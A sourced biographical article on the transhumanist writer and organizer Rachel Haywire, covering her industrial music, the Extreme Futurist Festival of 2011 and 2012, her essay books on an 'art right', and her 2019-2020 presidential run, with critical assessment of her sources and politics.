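# Rachel Haywire: transhumanist writer, event organizer and countercultural futurist

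## Entry into the transhumanist scene and early writing

Rachel Haywire is an American writer, industrial musician and event organizer who works on the artistic side of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits such as ageing, disease and fixed mental capacity. Her best-known project is the Extreme Futurist Festival, a two-day arts and technology event she co-founded in the Los Angeles area in 2011. She later published a book, *The New Art Right*, ran for president as an independent and moved to New York, where she has held salons and writes a newsletter, *The Cultural Futurist*. "Scaling the fringe is my trade," she told CanvasRebel, a site that interviews people in creative work. Most of her work has involved taking something from a small subculture and trying to find it a bigger audience.

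Independent reporting on Haywire starts with the festival. Most of what is known about her early career comes from her own accounts or from interviewers' introductions, which tend to be favorable.

### The movement she joined

LA Weekly's coverage of the first festival explained transhumanism to readers new to the subject as the idea that technology will let people radically alter ageing and the other side effects of being human. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) writes in *Transhumanism* that enhanced bodies get the attention, but the core argument concerns the mind, which transhumanists think can be reduced to information and so need not stay in its original brain.

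Many transhumanists also expect a technological singularity, a point at which artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes hard to foresee. Smithsonian Magazine's *How to Become the Engineers of Our Own Evolution* reports that believers place it around the middle of this century, and that other transhumanists expect technology to become part of ordinary life more gradually.

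The Singularity Institute and Humanity+ both matter to Haywire's story. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was "devoted to research on safe artificial intelligence", according to the 2009 blog post *michael anissimov guest blogging in*. It also organized the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on science, technology and the future. Humanity+ is the international membership organization for transhumanists, and its flagship publication was h+ Magazine.

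The people who had built the movement were mostly technical. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* traces much of the worldview to a mailing list of about a hundred people and singles out nine members, including the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and several inventors of cryptocurrency. All nine are men, and none became known as an artist.

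### From industrial music to the Singularity Institute

Haywire came to the transhumanist scene from industrial music, a harsh electronic style with noise and machine rhythms. She said in Brutal Resonance's *experiment haywire interview feb 2010* (2010) that her band, Experiment Haywire, began as a noise project around the spoken-word rants she performed on the street. By 2010 it had become a studio act with punk vocals, and she called its songs "dark and aggressive futurist anthems". She had also founded a performance group, Nuclear Riot Party, and a label, machineKUNT Records, which the music magazine Soundsphere billed as the only all-female industrial label in the world.

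Haywire was already making art from machinery while working on her first album, according to a Soundsphere interview apparently from 2009. She picked circuit boards and wires off the street and glued them together with broken machine parts and newspaper clippings, giving each collage a social or political message. She was finishing a degree in performing arts and hoped to write and direct plays. Her background included a good deal of practice at bringing unconventional people together, but no science or engineering. She later told Peter Clarke, who interviewed her for the magazine Merion West after her presidential run, that she had been in the underground scene since she was fifteen and had run events there.

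Haywire "began her career in futurism as an event planner" for the Singularity Institute, according to the writer Razib Khan's (2024) notes to his podcast interview with her. His notes are the only source for the job, and the information probably came from Haywire, since she was his guest. Khan gives no dates of employment and names no event. The most likely event is the Singularity Summit, but that is a guess.

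Haywire's connection to the institute's staff is better documented. Michael Anissimov was its media director and, according to the Alignment Forum's *Michael Anissimov*, co-organized the Summit from 2009 to 2012. He became Haywire's partner in the festival, and a blog post published two weeks before it opened, *ExtremeFuturistFest 12/16/2011 Los Angeles* (2011), credits him with publicizing it through the institute. So whatever the terms of her employment, by the end of 2011 she was working with someone near the centre of the organization.

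### What the "right-brain" faction wanted

Khan also places Haywire in the "right-brain" faction of the Bay Area transhumanist and futurist scene around 2010. The label comes from the popular psychology idea that the left half of the brain handles logic and the right half handles imagination. Khan does not define the faction further or name anyone else in it, and it may have been less organized than the word "faction" suggests.

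The festival's own publicity, reproduced in the November 2011 blog post, is the best evidence from the time of what they were after. In it, they promised a place where "the right brain and left brain merge" into an "Undivided Mind". They also claimed that the future begins "in the corridors of art, literature, and culture", and that people can bring it about only by connecting visionary thinkers with rule-breaking artists. On this account, art helps create a technological future because people have to imagine a thing and want it before they will build it or live in it.

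Haywire made the complaint against the engineers more directly to Clarke. She said transhumanism should focus on visions "rather than a cut-and-dry this-is-that", which was what she saw in technology. She wanted to turn it into a cultural movement, citing the Italian Renaissance, the Beatniks, the ravers and the cybergoths as precedents. Apart from the Renaissance, these are scenes that people mostly joined through music, books, clothes and nights out rather than through argument, and a research institute with a yearly conference does not offer those ways in. She was speaking after her presidential run, so some of this may be hindsight, but it is consistent with the festival's 2011 publicity.

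The complaint was only partly fair, because the established organizations were already starting to include the arts. h+ Magazine's 2009 description of its mission, reprinted by John Madera (2009) in *HERE is an interesting site*, included "creative expressions of humanity on a razor's edge" alongside longevity and the singularity. In May 2011, the Parsons design school in New York held a conference that brought robotics experts and life extensionists together with designers, according to the notice *Transhumanism Meets Design! May 14-15, 2011 NYC* (2011), and Humanity+ streamed it on its website.

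The Parsons event was a conference, but Haywire also wanted bands. In October 2011 she described a plan for scientists to speak on "all things transhumanist" alongside Futurist bands, with hackers and philosophers showing their films and artwork. Anissimov, who knew the conference circuit from the inside, told LA Weekly that the counterculture and futurist intellectuals blend together all the time in fiction, but that he had not seen people gather on that premise in real life. The gap they had both noticed was mainly social. Many people were writing about art and the future, but very few were spending a weekend at events with both neuroscientists and noise musicians.

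LA Weekly names the publisher Re/Search's 1980s books as an influence on the festival, notably the *Industrial Culture Handbook*, which covered the sound of early industrial music and the ideas around it. Haywire called Re/Search her "artistic ancestors".

### The Human 2.0 Council and the "antisocial media coach"

By late 2011 Haywire was living in Los Angeles and had founded the Human 2.0 Council. The name plays on the transhumanist habit of describing people as upgradable software. Nikola Danaylov (2012), in *Rachel Haywire*, the write-up of an interview for his podcast *Singularity 1 on 1*, calls the council a transhumanist network of artists and students "on the edge of society and media". He does not say how many members it had or what they did. Artists and students are likely recruits for a right-brain faction, so Haywire may have founded the council to give that loose tendency a name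 and a membership.

Danaylov also introduces her as an "antisocial media coach", a pun on "social media coach", which was a fairly new trade at the time. He asked her in the interview what it meant, but his write-up does not include her answer, and it is unclear whether she had clients or only used the title.

He also makes the larger claim that she "is credited for bringing DIY Transhumanism into the mainstream", but he does not say who credits her, and other parts of the introduction follow her publicity closely. He writes that she is known for bridging the gap between the counterculture and academia; the festival's advertisement asked people to imagine an event where "the bridge between the counterculture and academia is finally crossed". He describes the festival as focusing on radical performers and "voices of the new evolution", and Haywire used nearly the same words about it in an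 interview the next year. The line about the mainstream probably also comes from her publicity, which would make it weak evidence of her influence.

Do-it-yourself transhumanism, in which people modify their own bodies without waiting for doctors or laboratories, also had other public faces. The practice overlaps with what is now called biohacking. In 2011, Brian Saint-Paul's *Do It Yourself Transhumanism*, published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, described a woman who implanted devices under her own skin in her kitchen. She had put herself in hospital several times and nearly lost a fingertip trying to insert a magnetic disc. If the movement was entering the mainstream, it was at least partly because of stories like hers.

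### The *Singularity 1 on 1* interview

Danaylov posted the 34-minute interview on 28 January 2012, saying he had recorded it a couple of months earlier but had trouble putting it online. He admits he started out low on energy, having worked ten hours that day. His write-up lists the topics they discussed but quotes Haywire only once, so her views on most of them have to come from what she told other people before and after the interview.

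One topic was the difference between transhumanism and cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction about powerful technology in a rotten society. Both involve implants and virtual worlds, and they differ mainly in whether such a future is desirable. Haywire was drawn to both. In 2010 she told Brutal Resonance that she had always loved the "dystopic sounds and themes" of the bands Front 242 and Front Line Assembly. When Clarke asked for her ideal world years later, she described a setting familiar from cyberpunk, virtual realities in which people could live as a cyborg, a god or an animal.

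Danaylov also raised the Italian Futurists and what he calls their "fascist inclinations". The poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti founded the movement in 1909, celebrated speed, machines and war, and later supported Mussolini. Haywire seems to have come to Futurism through music. When Soundsphere asked her to choose dinner guests, living or dead, she picked Luigi Russolo, the Futurist whose manifesto *The Art of Noises* is a founding text of noise music. She wanted to ask him whether the movement was as misogynistic as people said, and to tell him about Delia Derbyshire, who composed with white noise in the 1960s. In her closing comment to Brutal Resonance, she demanded that Nazis get out of industrial music. These interviews don't establish how she weighed the Futurists' art against their politics when Danaylov asked, but they show that in 2010 she was openly hostile to fascist posturing among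 musicians, which is relevant given her later politics.

Haywire had started her band, her label and the performance group partly because so few women were releasing industrial music, and by February 2010 she felt her campaign to change that had succeeded. The transhumanist scene she was joining also had famous men at the forefront, but there were prominent women too. The blog post *H+ Summit @ Harvard* lists Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer, among the noted futurists who spoke at that Humanity+ gathering.

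They talked about do-it-yourself synthetic biology, human enhancement and the risks that early adopters run. Her later position was close to libertarian. She told Clarke that she opposes regulation of technology "95% of the time" and gave biohacking as one example, arguing that people should be able to do what they want with their own bodies. When he worried about reckless imitators, she answered that every movement has them and that the best anyone can do is set a high standard. That answer does little to address the problem of septic implants, but it is common among biohackers.

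Artificial intelligence was also on the list, with neurodiversity, ballet and flying as the ultimate freedom. The write-up does not include her 2011 opinion of AI. In Khan's notes from 2024, she regards it as one more tool, good for drafts and prototypes that an artist then has to reshape. The Singularity Institute was concerned with a very different question, whether machines smarter than people could be made safe at all. She may always have been more interested in the people around the institute than in its research problem.

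Haywire justified the whole enterprise by telling Danaylov that smart people can be cultured and cultured people can be smart. Intelligence and artistic merit are separate, she said, but "those two things should, can, and do exist at the same time". Her argument makes more sense as a reply to technologists who saw artists as decoration and artists who saw technologists as philistines than as a general statement, which hardly anyone would dispute. She was about to sell both groups tickets to the same event.

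### h+ Magazine, Acceler8or and the early writing

R.U. Sirius, who had edited the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000 and then h+ Magazine, ran the outlets most likely to publish someone like Haywire. He later started Acceler8or, a group blog on transhumanism, as Technoccult's *New Blog From R.U. Sirius* reported. Acceler8or published an interview with Haywire in October 2011, before the first festival, and another, Rikki Audax's *Extreme Futurist Fest* (2012), while she was raising money for the second festival.

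Both of those pieces are about her and were written by someone else. No h+ Magazine article under her byline has been found, and Danaylov, Khan and Audax don't mention one when introducing her. Khan and Audax instead credit her with a book, *Acidexia*, which was still forthcoming when she spoke to Soundsphere.

She told Soundsphere about another writing project, a website where musicians would publish essays and "strange dystopian fiction", but nothing about music or the music industry. She said musicians "are often looked at like idiots" and that she wanted to change that.

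## The Extreme Futurist Festival, 2011 and 2012

The Extreme Futurist Festival was Haywire's attempt to bring musicians and intellectuals together for a weekend. "I always wanted to unite the counterculture with the intelligentsia," she told Liz Ohanesian of LA Weekly at the first festival in December 2011. She modeled it on TED, the annual conference of short talks then held in Long Beach, and pictured "a counterculture, affordable TED" for the many brilliant people who would never have the money to attend the original.

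A place at TED cost several thousand dollars, but TED had been putting its talks online for free since 2006, so people who couldn't pay could still hear the speakers. They missed the company of other attendees, which a cheap festival could offer. Anissimov also wanted to differ from TED in subject matter, and told LA Weekly that the organizers were willing to take on more technical subjects than a TED audience might be comfortable with. This conflicts somewhat with Haywire's aim, because a talk too technical for TED will probably also lose some of the people who came for the bands.

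### Who founded it

Danaylov calls Haywire the festival's founder, as does Nikki Olson's essay *Visual Culture and Transhumanism* (2011), which ran on Danaylov's website three months before the festival opened. LA Weekly says Haywire co-founded the festival with Anissimov.

The two versions are compatible if Haywire had the idea and Anissimov joined her, which is roughly the story in a preview titled *ExtremeFuturistFest 12/16/2011 Los Angeles*. The preview credits Haywire with the idea but says she stressed that other people were important to the festival. It names Anissimov, who publicized the festival through the Singularity Institute, and an artist called Sniff Code, who designed the website. By the time of the event, Anissimov was talking like more than a publicist. He told LA Weekly that turning science fiction into fact was "the key thing that inspired me to do this conference". He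 and Haywire also appear together in a video of the festival's opening, which Danaylov posted with his interview. It seems fair to call Anissimov a co-founder while crediting Haywire with the original idea.

Anissimov brought an audience and some experience of conferences. According to his biography at The World Transformed, he co-created the concept for the Singularity Summit in 2005, when he was 21, and his blog, *Accelerating Future*, had more than 100,000 visitors a month. The biography also lists the New York Times and Time among the publications that covered the institute while he was its media director. It reads as if he wrote it himself, so the numbers may be inflated. Still, Haywire came from a small music scene, and a popular transhumanist blog would have reached people she couldn't. He may also have helped to recruit the scientists, though no source says so.

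Haywire supplied the festival's style. Olson thought transhumanism had become mainly an intellectual movement, much less interested in how it looked than the cyberpunk, psychedelic or industrial scenes were. She saw Haywire as an exception who deliberately used industrial imagery in both the festival and the Human 2.0 Council, and she thought the imagery made transhumanist ideas seem darker and more urgent. Haywire told her followers that transhumanism was "a lifestyle and an aesthetic" as well as a field of science. Sniff Code, who had written the science fiction novel *Clone*, was a natural choice for the website because his work already combined pictures with short essays and transhumanist poetry.

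Olson was working on a book about the singularity with Kim Solez, who later spoke at the festival. Many of the people who wrote about the event beforehand belonged to the same small circle as its organizers.

In advance publicity, Technoccult's *To Do in LA* described the Extreme Futurist Fest as what would result if "the original Burning Man was to meet the Singularity Summit." Burning Man, the annual gathering in the Nevada desert, was by then large and famous, and "original" presumably referred to its smaller, wilder early years.

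### Marina del Rey, December 2011

The first festival opened on Friday 16 December 2011 at the Courtyard Marriott in Marina del Rey, a harbour district on the west side of Los Angeles. It lasted two days and had short talks in the daytime, bands in the evening and art installations. The preview had listed nanotechnology, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, 3D printing, materials science, wearable computing, life extension and social networking as topics. The talks that LA Weekly describes were about artificial intelligence and the mind.

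Solez, a kidney pathologist at the University of Alberta, taught a course called "Technology and the Future of Medicine" and was working to put its lectures online for the public, which he described as "mainstreaming the technological singularity". At the festival he took up a proposal by the artificial intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel for a holiday called Future Day, which would bring ideas from the laboratory to everyone else. He argued that the public was already interested. Time had run a cover story about the singularity's best-known advocate, Ray Kurzweil, early in 2011, and IBM's computer Watson had won the quiz show Jeopardy at about the same time. He also cited the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, though he told the audience it would teach them nothing about science. Then he asked them how Future Day could become a reality. Ohanesian had no answer, but she wrote that the festival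 seemed like a start.

Randal Koene spoke on mind uploading through whole brain emulation. This would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then running a working model of it on a computer. If the model behaved as the original brain did, it would have the person's memories and ways of thinking, and many transhumanists would say it was the person.

Ohanesian thought Koene explained the concepts well enough for people whose only science came from "courses English majors had to take". She could follow the talk, though not all of it, and added that the subject required some background reading. Her reaction is useful because, as an arts reporter with no special knowledge of neuroscience, she was close to the audience Haywire wanted.

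The arts side was more varied. Visitors could try Code Hero, a video game that teaches the basics of making games, and see artwork by Black Iron Kisses and live video mixing by Circuit5. The evening acts included Hanin Elias, formerly of Atari Teenage Riot, a German band that mixed punk with hard electronic music. Visitors could also buy the Re/Search books that Haywire counted among her influences.

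Zac Finger, a comic book creator from Arizona, came closest to what Haywire had in mind. He had no evident connection to the organizers, but he heard about the festival on Reddit and made a new comic for it. *Singularity No. 0* took up the speakers' subject, "the automation of humanity" and what people are worth once it happens. Most of the rest of the programme only put science and art side by side, with lectures by day and music by night, so a visitor could easily come for one and skip the other.

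Ohanesian called the festival small but full of potential. She didn't expect it to become mass culture, but she thought plenty of people who read science fiction and listened to electronic music would understand it. Her article doesn't include attendance figures or ticket prices. The festival did sell tickets to the public, since a reader replied to Technoccult's notice saying they had just bought one. It is unclear how Haywire and Anissimov paid for the hotel and performers.

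### The TED comparison

By the following summer, Haywire was advertising the festival as "a TED conference for the counterculture", a phrase she told Audax came from LA Weekly. The festival's website also used the phrase.

Those words aren't in the body of LA Weekly's article. Ohanesian calls TED the festival's "obvious inspiration" but also writes that the gathering is "its own entity". The nearest match is Haywire's own remark about wanting a counterculture, affordable TED. A headline writer may have shortened that remark, which would mean the paper did print the phrase, but the comparison would still have come from Haywire. It is better evidence of how she wanted people to see the festival than of a journalist's independent view. The website's version also dropped "affordable".

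### Paying for a second festival

The second edition took place in Los Angeles on 21 and 22 December 2012 under the theme "Hack the Future". Terence McKenna, an American writer on psychedelic drugs who died in 2000, had predicted a great change in human consciousness for 21 December. That date also marked the end of a long cycle in the Maya calendar, which had led to much popular speculation about the end of the world. In its publicity, the festival cited McKenna and told readers that it was up to them to "become that shift".

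This was clever marketing, and it suited the subject. McKenna's prediction and the singularity both involve a date after which everything is different. Critics of both usually object that they encourage people to sit and wait. "Hack the Future" was a call to act instead, and the speakers and performers were left to suggest specific actions.

Haywire crowdfunded the festival on RocketHub after an unspecified problem with Kickstarter, a much larger rival. She told Audax that RocketHub had put the festival on its front page and helped to promote it, and that the site's interest in science and technology suited her. She added that a NASA project had just found funding there.

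The campaign had reached its $20,000 goal by 20 August 2012, when Kurzweil's website ran an extract from Audax's interview. The event was still four months away. The final total is unknown. Humanity+ was also a sponsor, though it is unclear how much money it gave, if any.

Laughing Squid, a blog about art and technology, listed tickets at $70 for the festival and its closing show, or $35 for the show alone. At those prices, Haywire could reasonably call the event affordable, at least for people who lived nearby. But she needed other money too. She would have had to sell about 285 of the $70 tickets to match the crowdfunding goal, and she could not count on that for a festival that a reporter had called small the year before.

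Koene came back to give a keynote. The other main attraction was far more expensive to stage than a lecture.

### The machine show

Survival Research Laboratories, or SRL, is a group of artists and engineers that Mark Pauline founded in San Francisco in 1978. It builds large remote-controlled machines and sets them against each other in front of an audience. Boing Boing (2012), announcing the Los Angeles show, quoted the group's description of its performances as "ritualized interactions between machines, robots, and special effects devices" on themes of social and political satire. People take part only as operators or spectators.

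SRL was a good choice for Haywire. Re/Search's *Industrial Culture Handbook*, which helped to inspire the festival, has a section on Pauline. SRL was also close to the "original Burning Man" of the 2011 publicity, since Make:'s *Showtime Prep at Survival Research Laboratories* (2012) credits the group with an important influence on machine art from before Burning Man existed.

SRL was an odder choice for a transhumanist event. Transhumanists hope to merge with machines, or at least to live longer because of them. At an SRL show, machines wreck things while people keep their distance. Koene explained how a mind might move into a computer, while Pauline's group made fun of people's relationship with machines. That contrast was probably part of the appeal for Haywire, who had always liked dystopian music.

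Each machine was about the size of a car, according to Make magazine, and the crew had to truck them down from a workshop in Petaluma, north of San Francisco. The advance list included a flame-throwing industrial robot arm, a hovercraft, the Spine Robot and the Big Shockwave Cannon. Make advised attendees to bring good hearing protection.

The $20,000 campaign evidently did not cover all of this. On 30 November, three weeks before the show, Dorkbot San Francisco (2012), a meeting for "people doing strange things with electricity", was also a party and fundraiser for the festival. The organizers asked for donations of $10 to $100 towards bleachers and SRL's other expenses. Pauline showed videos of past performances. The filmmaker Tiffany Shlain explained how she made films from material people sent her from all over the world, and Amy Critchett presented a plan to cover part of the Bay Bridge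 in LED lights. Ken Goldberg, a professor at Berkeley, showed art driven by live earthquake data. In one of his projects, a ballet dancer had performed to music that changed as the ground moved.

The fundraiser is a reason to qualify Anissimov's remark that he hadn't seen such gatherings in real life. Artists and engineers in San Francisco were already meeting, and some of them were well established. Haywire and Anissimov added punk and industrial bands and transhumanist talks on uploading and life extension.

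Volunteers helped in Los Angeles too. *SRL @ XFF*, a studio's account of the preparations, is by an artist who had interned with Pauline in the 1990s and ran a series of workshops to make props for him. The props were "concrete and sonotube wobbles filled with gak", wobbling objects made from concrete and cardboard casting tubes with slime inside. The account thanks eight people and groups by name. The festival drew on a network of friends that Pauline had built over decades, and without it such a show would have been hard to put on for $35 a head.

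The show went ahead on 22 December. *Survival Research Labs Performance at Extreme Futurist Festival 2012* (Blazenhoff, 2012), published two days later, includes photographs of the Spine Robot, the Inchworm and other machines. The photographs are better evidence of what took part than the accompanying list, which comes from SRL's own website and matches the one from before the event.

A filmmaker, Steve Bage, recorded the planning and the closing-night performance with nineteen cameras. Survival Research Laboratories advertised a free screening at the University of Southern California in April 2018, with Bage and Pauline answering questions. Laughing Squid's *Documentary on 2012 Survival Research Laboratories Show at the Extreme Futurist Fest* reported that the film went up on YouTube in January 2019 after four years of work.

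Most of that attention went to SRL. Boing Boing and Make: announced a rare performance in Los Angeles without mentioning the Extreme Futurist Festival. Blazenhoff names the festival but doesn't cover its talks or bands. There is no known independent review of the rest of the second edition, and no known attendance figure. Haywire had attached her festival to a group with a large following, but those people could buy a ticket for the SRL show alone, and it is unclear whether they also came to hear Koene.

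### After 2012

There is no sign of a third festival in December 2013, or of an announcement that Haywire was planning one. It is unclear why she stopped. Money may have been one reason, since the second festival had needed a crowdfunding campaign, a fundraiser and a lot of volunteer labour. The Extreme Futures Technology Fest of 2015 and 2016 had a similar name, but there is no evidence that Haywire was involved in it.

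She stayed on the transhumanist circuit. The science and science fiction site io9 named her as one of five speakers at Transhuman Visions, a conference at Fort Mason in San Francisco on 1 February 2014, and used her picture in its announcement. The others it named were R.U. Sirius, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, the novelist and mathematician Rudy Rucker and the writer Zoltan Istvan. The conference ran for twelve hours and cost $35. The list of intended attendees began with "extreme futurists" and included biohackers, "immortalists" and Singularitarians.

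## The New Art Right and the presidential campaign

Haywire published a book of political essays in 2015, the year after the Fort Mason conference, and by 2019 she was running for president. By her account, which Khan summarizes in the notes to his podcast, Unsupervised Learning (2024), the Bay Area scene had already changed. In the early 2010s it was socially libertarian, and very different groups mixed freely. Then a progressive cultural script took hold, and people began to notice the threat of cancellation. Khan doesn't say that this change drew her into politics.

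She dates the turning point to 2013, when Pax Dickinson lost his job as chief technology officer of the news site Business Insider over his tweets. Khan's notes call the tweets "edgy", while critics at the time called them sexist and racist. Because Business Insider was in New York, the dismissal makes more sense as the moment when people in Haywire's circle saw that they could lose a job over a tweet than as a change in the Bay Area itself.

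This is Haywire's interpretation eleven years later, and her quarrel with the left may have begun earlier. One target of her 2015 book is Occupy, the protest movement against economic inequality that began in September 2011, before her first festival. Her campaign website, quoted in New Pop Lit's *Futurist Stylistics*, described a "political journey from the far left to the dissident right to beyond the center". "Dissident right" is a loose name for people to the right of mainstream conservatism.

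### From *Acidexia* to *The New Art Right*

Haywire's first book, *Acidexia*, was a travel memoir. An author note on the bookseller Blackwell's website describes it as a journey "through the North American zeitgeist". It probably came out between her interviews with Soundsphere and Audax, and its publisher is unclear.

In 2015 Arktos, a publisher known for far-right books, published Haywire's *The New Reaction*, a 66-page collection of fifteen short political essays. Mark Dyal, who has written about football ultras for the same publisher, wrote the foreword. Preston (2015), an anarchist writer, gives the fullest account of the book's contents in an admiring review on the far-right site Affirmative Right.

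According to Preston, the book mainly targets progressives who follow every fashion but think of themselves as an avant-garde. Haywire calls the country "the United States of Social Causes" and mocks wealthy young women who get arrested at Occupy protests while carrying designer handbags. She likes to reverse political labels, calling liberals the new conservatives and saying that the "right-wing is the proletariat". She also argues that people who live on the streets are less likely to be Marxists than Social Darwinists, who see life as a contest that the strong win. Preston finds this poignant but mentions no evidence for it.

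The book ends with a call for a revolt by the one percent, by which she means free spirits, not the rich. A revolt by a small elite against the herd fits badly with the line about the proletariat, which casts the right as the downtrodden majority. Preston wouldn't mind, since he says the book has no system and isn't a manifesto. He places Haywire in a line of thinkers that runs from Max Stirner, the nineteenth-century philosopher who held that no cause has a claim on the individual, through Nietzsche and Foucault. According to the publisher's synopsis, Haywire, who was running the political magazine *Trigger Warning* at the time, also rejected parties, hierarchies and orthodoxies of every kind, on the grounds that "being ruled is being ruled, control is control".

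*The New Art Right* is an expanded edition of the same book. A shop listing, iMusic's *The New Art Right*, gives the publisher as Manticore Press, the release date as 7 August 2018 and the length as 94 pages. Dyal writes on the publisher's page, Manticore Press' *The New Art Right*, that the new edition adds nine essays, three of them new to print. If all fifteen original pieces stayed in, the average length is under four pages, which allows provocation but little argument. At least one piece, "The Kingdom", is fiction. New Pop Lit excerpted the story, which opens with a woman blowing up a world of wires and pixels.

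The publisher promises attacks on both "the feminist Left and the patriarchal Right". Dyal says the book is "no longer a statement of uneasy belonging", which suggests he thought the first edition was one.

Haywire explained the idea most clearly to Clarke, saying that the book is about politics and art and "merging them together and creating new hybrids". She thinks politics is a form of self-expression, and so a form of art, unless it has become "hyper-bureaucratic" machinery. She said musicians and artists already put political messages in their work, but a lot of it is "pretty left-wing", and she wanted more from the center-right, the right and "all sorts of different 'wings'". When Clarke quoted the conservative publisher Andrew Breitbart's line that politics is downstream of culture, Haywire said that was what she had been trying to do.

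She wants a wider range of political art because she expects art to change what people will later vote for. Even someone who dislikes right-wing art can easily agree with wanting a wider range, but it is harder to accept that art will have this effect. Her definition leaves out the machinery governments use to write laws and budgets, and a movement that finds this machinery dull will have trouble getting what it wants.

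"Dark bohemia" is the book's most repeated slogan and the hardest to define. Clarke lists it, without explanation, among the terms Haywire drops into casual conversation. Manticore Press promises readers "the enlightenment of Dark Bohemia", and Dyal uses the phrase for a new people the book is supposed to bring into being. None of them quotes a definition from Haywire, and the phrase may express a mood more than a concept.

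### Objections to an art right

There is no known critical review of the book. The most substantive sceptic of the wider idea is Orup, whose New Art Examiner essay *Offline with the Art Right* covers two New York events in January 2025, one of them hosted by Haywire. He suspects that people in the scene are comfortable in "a free and unmistakably postmodern marketplace of radical positions" and don't much want to leave it. He writes that the scene may work best as a social club that both fights progressive disapproval and thrives on it.

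If Orup is right, the art right depends on the culture it complains about, because it needs that culture's limits in order to break them. Haywire is not known to have replied to Orup, but she gave Clarke a partial answer years earlier. She said that the opposite of transgressive is "banal", and that art breaks boundaries when it makes people think of things in a new way. By that definition, art can break boundaries without offending progressives. Orup is also closer to her view than his scepticism suggests, since he thinks only something on the right has a chance of breaking through.

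Orup reports another objection from the other event, a panel on contemporary art. Anna Khachiyan, a host of the podcast *Red Scare*, disputed the claim that social justice politics had made art dull, and blamed competition on the internet and social media instead. This is a serious problem for Haywire's argument because right-wing artists use the same platforms. Adding more of them would change the politics of the art without making it less dull.

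### Neoreaction

The title *The New Reaction* alludes to neoreaction, an online movement that rejects democracy and equality. Its best-known writers are Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who wants states run like companies under a chief executive, and the British philosopher Nick Land, whose essay *The Dark Enlightenment* gave the movement its other name.

Haywire had some involvement with the dissident right, but it is hard to say how much. Preston's impression is that her "participation in neo-reactionary politics" was what Foucault called a "limit-experience", something a person does to push past the limits placed on them. That would make it closer to an experiment than a conviction. But Preston is an admirer guessing at Haywire's motives. Her campaign website is better evidence, because on it she described the dissident right as a stage in her own politics that she had left by 2019.

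The other documented links are weak. Khan and Haywire alluded to Land's influence on the Dark Enlightenment. The notes for *EP69 Rachel Haywire on Free Thinking & Expression* (2020), a July episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast, list neoreactionaries as a topic and Yarvin among the people mentioned. They also list antisemitism, anarchism and "defending cosmopolitanism". A committed reactionary would be unlikely to defend cosmopolitanism. The notes don't record what Haywire said about any of these, and many people who discuss Yarvin disagree with him.

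### The 2020 campaign

The U.S. Transhumanist Party was tiny. Zoltan Istvan, who had been on the bill with Haywire at Fort Mason, founded it in 2014 and received 95 write-in votes in the 2016 presidential election, according to *Transhumanist Party* on Kris Yotam's wiki. In July 2018 the party had 1,000 members, of whom 704 could vote in the United States.

On 2 May 2019, Haywire told the host of the podcast Other Life (2019) that she was running for president as a candidate for the party, though she still had to win its nomination. A party notice on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, which reposts futurist news, lists her in an online debate on 3 August with Charles Holsopple and Johannon Ben Zion. Members were due to vote from 11 to 17 August, but the party extended the campaign.

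By mid-September the field had grown to nine candidates. The Milwaukee Record's *Long live candidate Harris*, a profile of one rival, calls Haywire a "San Franciscan cyberpunk" and lists her next to the owner of a nuclear engineering company and an "extraterrestrial-human hybrid" called Vrillon. Five candidates debated on 14 September, but it is unclear whether Haywire was one of them. Online voting was due to open on 21 September and last a week, and anyone could join the party in about ten seconds by filling in a form.

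Ben Zion won. The party's chairman announced the result on 6 October at RAAD Fest in Las Vegas, according to a repost by the Lifeboat Foundation. It is unclear how many votes Haywire received, or whether she was still a candidate when voting began. There is no known announcement that she withdrew.

Clarke describes her campaign as a recent run "as an Independent". Haywire told him she had just seen the documentary series *Unnatural Selection*, released in October 2019, so they probably spoke after the primary. She may have continued her campaign alone after Ben Zion won, or "independent" may just have meant that she belonged to neither main party. The Jim Rutt Show's notes give both versions, with a run "in the transhumanist party" in the list of topics and a run as an independent in the biography. Podcast guests usually supply their own biographies, so she probably preferred to call it an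 independent run by then.

The difference had little practical effect. There is no sign that an independent campaign got her onto the ballot in any state, and the nomination wouldn't have either. Ben Zion left the party in June 2020, and his replacement, Charlie Kam, had no ballot access.

Nobody involved could have expected Haywire to win, and her campaign website promised "plans to defeat Trump using a pirate spaceship". New Pop Lit described her as an example of "politics as performance". She would probably have taken that as praise, since she told Clarke that "we need to make politics entertaining".

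Haywire's music was part of the same project. When Clarke arrived at a San Francisco loft for the interview, she put on her latest album, *Alternative Technology*, which he describes as industrial rock with transhumanist themes. She was pitching a new form of government at the time, and on the second track, "Optimized", she jokes about start-up founders by singing that she has really big ideas and wants the listener to "check out my pitch deck".

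### What she wanted

Haywire calls herself an anarchist, but she told Clarke that she wanted more governments. They would compete as "experimental societies", and people would choose between them as they choose between shops. Her model was Neal Stephenson's 1995 novel *The Diamond Age*, in which people belong to tribes with their own laws and customs instead of to nation states. She also loved seasteading, the plan to build self-governing cities at sea, though she thought it had stalled. She was more excited about a friend north of Portland who was using drones and robots to build a settlement and planned to declare himself its sovereign king.

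Clarke asked whether such a founder would be corrupted by power like any other ruler. Haywire agreed that seeking power is human nature, but said transhumanists hope to go beyond it. She said that after the next step in evolution, people may no longer be "power-hungry monkeys". This is a weak answer, because the friend planned to be king now, before any such change in human nature.

Her own comparison offered a better answer, which is that a shop has to treat its customers decently because they can leave. But this protects people only if they can afford to move and another government will take them. Stephenson saw this difficulty, and his heroine starts out poor, with no tribe to protect her. Yarvin has also proposed a patchwork of small competing states that people could leave. The resemblance doesn't show that Haywire took the idea from him, since many libertarians hold some version of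 it and she credited a novel.

The freedom to leave also helps to explain her view of regulation. She opposed it "95% of the time" because she thought it slowed technology down, but she made an exception for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. She said "horrible things" were happening because of some players in the industry, whom she didn't name. Although she didn't give this reason, it makes sense for someone with her views to want rules for cryonics, because customers can't complain or switch to a competitor once they are frozen.

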